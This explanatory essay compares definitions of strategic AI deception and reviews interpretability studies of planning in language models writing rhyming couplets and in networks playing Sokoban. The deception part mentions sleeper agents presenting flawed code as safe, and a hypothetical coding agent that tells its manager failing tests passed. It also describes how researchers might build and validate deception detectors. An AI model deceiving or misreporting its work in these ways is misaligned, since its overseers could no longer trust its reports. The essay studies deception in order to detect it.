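James Mahon, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of deception as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs and intentions, so some have proposed definitions that require less.

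Christian Tarsney calls a statement deceptive if it tends to move people's beliefs further from those they would hold with all the relevant information and enough time to think. Leonard Dung's minimal definition counts behaviour as deceptive if it causes false beliefs and occurs because those beliefs serve the system's goals. Dung attributes a goal to a system whenever doing so helps explain or predict what it does.

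Thormann (2026) objects in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* that these definitions can include honest mistakes. Suppose a model has learned from internet forums that there is a seahorse emoji, although there isn't one. It tells a user that the emoji exists and links to a forum post as evidence. The statement is deceptive by Tarsney's definition, even though the model represents it as true. It may also be deceptive by Dung's definition if convincing the user serves a goal such as getting good feedback.

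Thormann instead defines strategic deception using simplified versions of belief and desire, called g-beliefs and g-desires, whose function is to guide behaviour together. A g-desire for *q* and a g-belief that *p* tend to produce behaviour that brings about *q* if *p* is true. The two must also combine flexibly, so that changing either one can change the behaviour. A thermostat has both in a very limited form, since it compares the measured temperature with an adjustable target, but an animal's fixed warning call does not qualify.

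On this definition, a system strategically deceives someone if three conditions hold:

1. Its behaviour causes the other to g-believe something false, or prevents them from g-believing the truth.
2. The system g-believes that the claim is false.
3. The behaviour results from its g-desire that the other g-believe the claim, together with its g-belief that the behaviour will achieve this.

| Definition | Can an honest mistake count? | Can a trained reflex count? |
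|---|---|---|
| Traditional | No | No |
| Tarsney | Yes | Yes |
| Dung | Yes, if the false belief serves a goal | Yes, if the false belief serves a goal |
| Thormann | No | No |

The comparison is slightly unfair to Tarsney and Dung, as Thormann acknowledges. Tarsney was defining deceptive statements, and Dung was defining a minimal ability to deceive. Their definitions may also be better for some purposes, such as protecting users from false claims, where it may not matter why a model makes them.

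The choice of definition affects whether researchers would call a sleeper agent deceptive. If the model presents flawed code as safe, the statement could be deceptive by Tarsney's definition whatever happens inside the model. Thormann's definition also requires that the model represent what the user will come to believe and that this representation help produce the behaviour, so a response to the year 2024 alone would not be enough.

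Thormann's definition gives researchers something to look for. Wentao Zhu and colleagues found that probes could read a story character's beliefs from a language model's activations. Thormann proposes looking for a similar representation of what the model's answer will lead its listener to believe. Researchers could then disrupt that representation and see whether the model becomes worse at deceiving. They would still need clear examples of deception to test this, so a better definition doesn't remove the labelling problem.

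### Whether a probe needs a settled theory

A reader of Angelou and Smith's post commented that partial solutions could be very useful even if nobody knew how deception relates to a model's algorithms. One author agreed that a supervised probe for a particular undesirable behaviour might not require that knowledge. But researchers would still have to specify the behaviour, and lying is hard to specify without mentioning belief.

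*No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that such probes only postpone the work of understanding a model. Researchers can build a probe with little effort, but then have to establish what it detects. This is manageable when the probe is meant to detect attempts to make a model break its rules, because people can usually recognise those attempts from the text. It is harder for deception, because deceptive text may look honest.

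The reply is still good if researchers can narrow down the labels by studying behaviour in varied situations. Suppose a coding agent sees a test fail but tells its manager that all the tests passed. Researchers could repeat the task with one change at a time. In one version, the manager has already seen the failed test. In another, the manager rewards accurate reports of failure. In others, the agent receives a faulty message that the test passed, or an instruction to write a story about a dishonest programmer.

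If the agent makes the false report mainly when the manager could believe it and the belief would help the agent, tactical deception explains the report better than a fixed reflex does. The faulty message provides examples of honest mistakes, and the story examples of fiction. Together, these cases give researchers labels that depend on more than a single suspicious sentence, though they don't prove that the agent has beliefs in the fullest sense.

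Researchers could then take a probe trained only on instruction pairs and set its threshold using ordinary conversations. The evidence for the probe would be strong if it flagged, say, 90 per cent of the tactical reports but only about 1 per cent of the mistakes and stories, did so on new tasks and models, and caught cases that a text-only monitor missed. If it flagged the stories as often as the tactical reports, researchers should not call it a detector of deceptive intent, though it might still help find false statements.

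Smith and colleagues propose another test that doesn't require a label for each statement. Two equally skilled models play a game in which lying is sometimes an advantage, and only one of them can use the detector. If neither had it, each should win about half the games. If the player with the detector won 58 per cent of 400 games, the result would be more than three standard errors above 50 per cent, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

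In Werewolf, players with a secret role have more reason to lie, so a deception detector might learn to recognise the role instead of the lying. To rule out such easier clues, Smith and colleagues suggest testing the detector on different versions of the game and on related games. They would also check whether using it improves on reading the opponent's written reasoning alone.

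## Planning in rhyming verse and in a box-pushing game

Claims that a network plans are easier to test than claims that it deceives, because researchers can compare the supposed plan with the words or moves that follow. Researchers have claimed to find planning in a language model that writes rhymes and in networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game. In both cases, they used the network's activations to predict a later output, then changed the activations and checked whether the output changed too. They disagree about how much of this counts as planning.

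### The carrot and the rabbit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The model could have improvised, writing one word after another and choosing a rhyme only when the line had to end. Or it could have planned, settling on a candidate such as "rabbit" before the line began and writing words that lead up to it. If the model improvises, activity specific to "rabbit" should matter only at the end of the line. If it plans, that activity should appear before the line begins, and suppressing it should change the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

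Lindsey and colleagues expected improvisation. They proceeded as follows:

1. They approximated the model with 30 million features learned without labels, and named the relevant ones.
2. They started from the output "rabbit" and traced back which features had contributed to it. Some of the most important were active at the newline, the token between the two lines. Features for the sound of "it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" there.
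3. They suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, and the model ended its line with "habit" much more often.
4. They suppressed both words and turned up a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. They tried this at one token after another, and it affected the final word only at the newline.
5. They traced the word "like" in the same way. The "rabbit" features had promoted features for comparisons, and suppressing "rabbit" led to a different transition, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".
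6. They turned up the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended with the chosen word in 70 per cent of cases.

The change in the middle of the line is the best evidence against improvisation. A model that improvises might encode the required sound at the start, but making "rabbit" unavailable should not cause it to drop "like a starving".

The 70 per cent figure shows that the model can write towards a word that researchers supply, but not how often it supplies one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their features missed some plans. They also chose to present cases where their method had worked, and it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But they settled the features' names before the interventions,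 so they could not adjust them to suit the results.

The "green" feature is active wherever the word appears, even when it is misspelt, so nothing about the feature itself marks it as part of a plan. Lindsey and colleagues called it a planning feature because of where in a poem it was active and how the rest of the line depended on it.

### Repeating the test on open models

Other researchers could not repeat the experiment on Haiku, because Anthropic has not released the model or its features. They tested open models instead and got mixed results.

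Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, which continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They counted this as planning only if some group of features pointed to a later word, and suppressing that group removed the later word and changed both the next word and at least one word in between. No group met all these conditions. The features for "habit" mattered only at the last word, as expected if the model was improvising.

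The same model did plan in some programming tasks, by the same definition. In one, it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which programmers write as "1" because they count from zero. When it was about to write a comma, a feature already pointed to the "1" that came eight tokens later. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and never wrote the "1".

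In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) drew the much broader conclusion that such planning is universal. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer a model towards a rhyme, they averaged its activations for first lines ending in that rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference while the model processed a new first line. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

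In most of these models, the steering worked well only at the last word of the first line. That makes the changed rhyme weak evidence of planning, because a model that chooses its rhyme only at the end of the second line must also use that word. In a better test, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model complete what was left. It produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line had made that rhyme more likely.

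Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, ran a similar test on Qwen-3 models and found little sign that the words leading up to a rhyme help to produce it. When they changed the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. They then gave each model two unfinished second lines, one it had written with the changed features and one it had written without them. With the features still changed, the model was about equally likely to finish either line with the new rhyme. However, Maar and colleagues had removed the first line, while Hanna and Ameisen kept both the line and the changed features, which could have hidden a small contribution from the words leading up to the rhyme.

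Hanna and Ameisen found clearer planning over a shorter distance. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it names the profession. The largest model whose features they studied, with 14 billion parameters, usually got this right. Features for "accountant" were active before the article, and suppressing them made "an" less likely. In mid-sized models that wrongly chose "a", amplifying those features fivefold made "an" much more likely.

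In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui found that probes could decode the coming rhyme at the newline in the largest models of three families. To test whether the models used this information at the newline, they replaced the activations at one position with those from a poem with a different rhyme, then counted how often the new line took the other poem's rhyme. The table shows the results of replacing the activations in every layer.

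| Model | Replaced at the last word of line one | Replaced at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma relied on the newline. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, parts of the model that copy information from one token to another. They used five pairs of poems, but the gap between the models is far too large to be due to the small sample alone. They measured only the rhyme, so this experiment doesn't show that the newline shaped the words between it and the rhyme.

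*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) found no plan at the newline in four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. In one experiment with Gemma 2 2B, turning up a word's feature at the newline made that word the first in the line in 703 of 720 samples, but did not change the rhyme to match it. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out." Jacopin also replaced the newline's activations with those from a poem that differed only in its rhyme. The other poem's rhyme then appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

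Jacopin did reproduce the original finding that interventions worked at only one position. But this position was at or near the end of the prompt, right before the rhyming word, where random features also had most of their effect. A single effective position is therefore evidence of planning only if it comes well before the word, as it did in Haiku. Jacopin sees these results as limiting where the Haiku finding applies rather than refuting it, since the models tested were far smaller.

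### Thinking time in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player moves around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull, so one bad push may make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play by rewarding it for progress. They gave it no model of the game's rules and no procedure for looking ahead. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

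The network solved 99 per cent of new puzzles from the easiest set, and it solved more puzzles when the researchers gave it extra computation before its first move. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a network of the same design and found that six extra steps raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent. In some levels, the extra steps stopped it from pushing the first box too early.

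Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data and benefit from more time. Many definitions instead require a system to simulate possible futures with an explicit model. Guez and colleagues asked whether such a definition should exclude a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly.

Their evidence doesn't show whether the network uses the extra time to work out a route or to apply complicated rules of thumb that take several rounds to compute.

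### Reading and changing the route

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of this kind. By their definition, a planner has to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They looked for two variables that a planner could use, each with a value for every square of the grid:

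- **Agent Approach Direction**: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never".
- **Box Push Direction**: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

Each layer of the network keeps 32 numbers for every square. A probe used these numbers to score each of the five possible values, with a separate set of weights for each value, and chose the one with the highest score. The researchers took the labels from what the network did later in the game, so nobody had to judge what it intended. The probes were much more accurate than similar ones given only the board.

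When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' outputs as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Parts of a route grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, often at the same time. Some routes changed before the agent had followed them. In one level, the arrows first showed a short route that would not work, then a longer one that would. In another, a box's route changed to lead to a different target. After five extra steps (15 more rounds of computation), the arrows matched the agent's later moves better.

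The researchers then tried to change the route. For each variable, they used 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs, in which the agent would normally take the shorter of two routes. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route. They also changed the activations for one square by adding the weights for a direction that led along the long route.

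Suppose, with invented numbers, that a square has the activation (1, 2), and that the probe's weights are (−1, 2) for "right" and (2, −1) for "never". "Right" scores 3 and "never" scores 0. Adding the weights for "never" changes the activation to (3, 1), so "right" now scores −1 and "never" scores 5. Arithmetic guarantees this change in the probe's reading, so it isn't evidence about the network. The test is whether the agent then takes the long route, and the table shows how often it solved the level that way.

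| Layer | Agent's route: probe's weights | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: probe's weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe's weights did better in every case. But the random weights worked surprisingly often, so some of the successes may have come from disturbing the short route in any way. "Never" may also have acted like a wall, which would send even an agent without a plan the other way.

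Taufeeque and colleagues changed the direction that the network represented at a box's current square, using difficult levels that they had not designed for this test. The box moved as intended 49.3 per cent of the time. The change often failed when the push would obviously have trapped the box. When the researchers counted an attempt as successful if any of the three other directions worked, the figure rose to 82.5 per cent. Changing the direction represented for the agent itself worked only 7.1 per cent of the time, far less often than in the levels designed by Bush and colleagues. The box variable is therefore the better candidate for the network's plan. It also predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

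The network also sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, although each step carries a small penalty. The routes that the probes decoded changed 60 per cent faster during these circles than at other times. Apparently, the network had learned in training to pace so that it had more time to plan.

### How the definition changes the verdict

These studies use at least three standards for planning. The least demanding requires only that the network represent a future output. A stricter one also requires that this representation shape the steps that lead to the output. The most demanding requires that the network compare alternatives before choosing one.

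| System | Represents a future output | Lets it shape earlier steps | Weighs alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, couplets | Yes, in about half the poems | Yes, in the cases studied | Two candidate words, but no known comparison of the lines leading to them |
| Gemma-2-2B, carrot couplet | Not before the last word, as far as the method could tell | No | No evidence |
| Qwen-3, couplets | Yes, in the larger models | Disputed | No evidence |
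| Qwen-3 14B, "a" or "an" | Yes | Yes, by one word | No evidence |
| Sokoban networks | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

The Sokoban dispute is the clearest example of how similar measurements can lead to different verdicts. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted their probes from those of Bush and colleagues, and also saw a route change before the agent followed it. Bush and colleagues took such changes as signs that the network evaluates its plans, the last requirement in their definition of planning.

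Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching for one, which they define as producing several plans, predicting how good each would be and selecting the best. They found no internal value for each plan and no sign that the network held several complete plans at once. The extra time a level needed also did not depend on how many positions a standard search program had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network has a plan but does not search. It may keep improving a single plan. Bush and colleagues could count that as evaluation, so the two groups disagree less about the network than their conclusions suggest.

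### Whether anyone needed the idea of planning

Lindsey and colleagues could have reported all their measurements without the word "plan", for example by saying that a feature for "rabbit" is active at the newline and that suppressing it changes the words that follow. Their method of tracing features back from an output does not use the concept of planning, and it produced a result they had not expected. They did need the categories of word, line and rhyme, which describe language rather than the mind.

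The idea of planning mattered more for the next step, because it led the researchers to the experiment that best separates planning from improvisation. Someone who had found the "rabbit" feature would have little reason to trace the word "like" unless they wondered whether earlier words were chosen to lead to the line's ending.

In Sokoban, behavioural categories entered earlier, when Bush and colleagues chose their two variables because a planner would find them useful. An algorithm without labels might have found the same directions, but someone would still have had to compare them with the agent's later moves to name them.

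Starting with a definition need not make these findings circular, just as Millikan's assumption about charge did not make his circular. A network can fail to meet the definition that Nainani and colleagues used, as Gemma-2-2B did with its rhyme. Their definition also has a "can't say" category for unclear cases, such as when the later word already appears in the prompt or when an intervention produces nonsense.

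Other definitions of planning decide the answer in advance. Hanna and Ameisen point out that if planning only means that a probe can predict a later output, then a program that always prints the same word is planning. If planning requires an explicit model of the game, the Sokoban network can be ruled out without recording from it. In the theta debate, the reply that a motionless animal was planning to move had the same problem.

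A definition can also include an accidental detail of the first example. Haiku's candidate rhymes were active at the newline, so that was a natural place to look in other models. But a model could store its planned rhyme at the last word of the first line and still write towards it, and a test confined to the newline would miss this. Checking whether the middle of the second line changes with the planned rhyme avoids the problem, because this can reveal planning wherever the model stores the rhyme.
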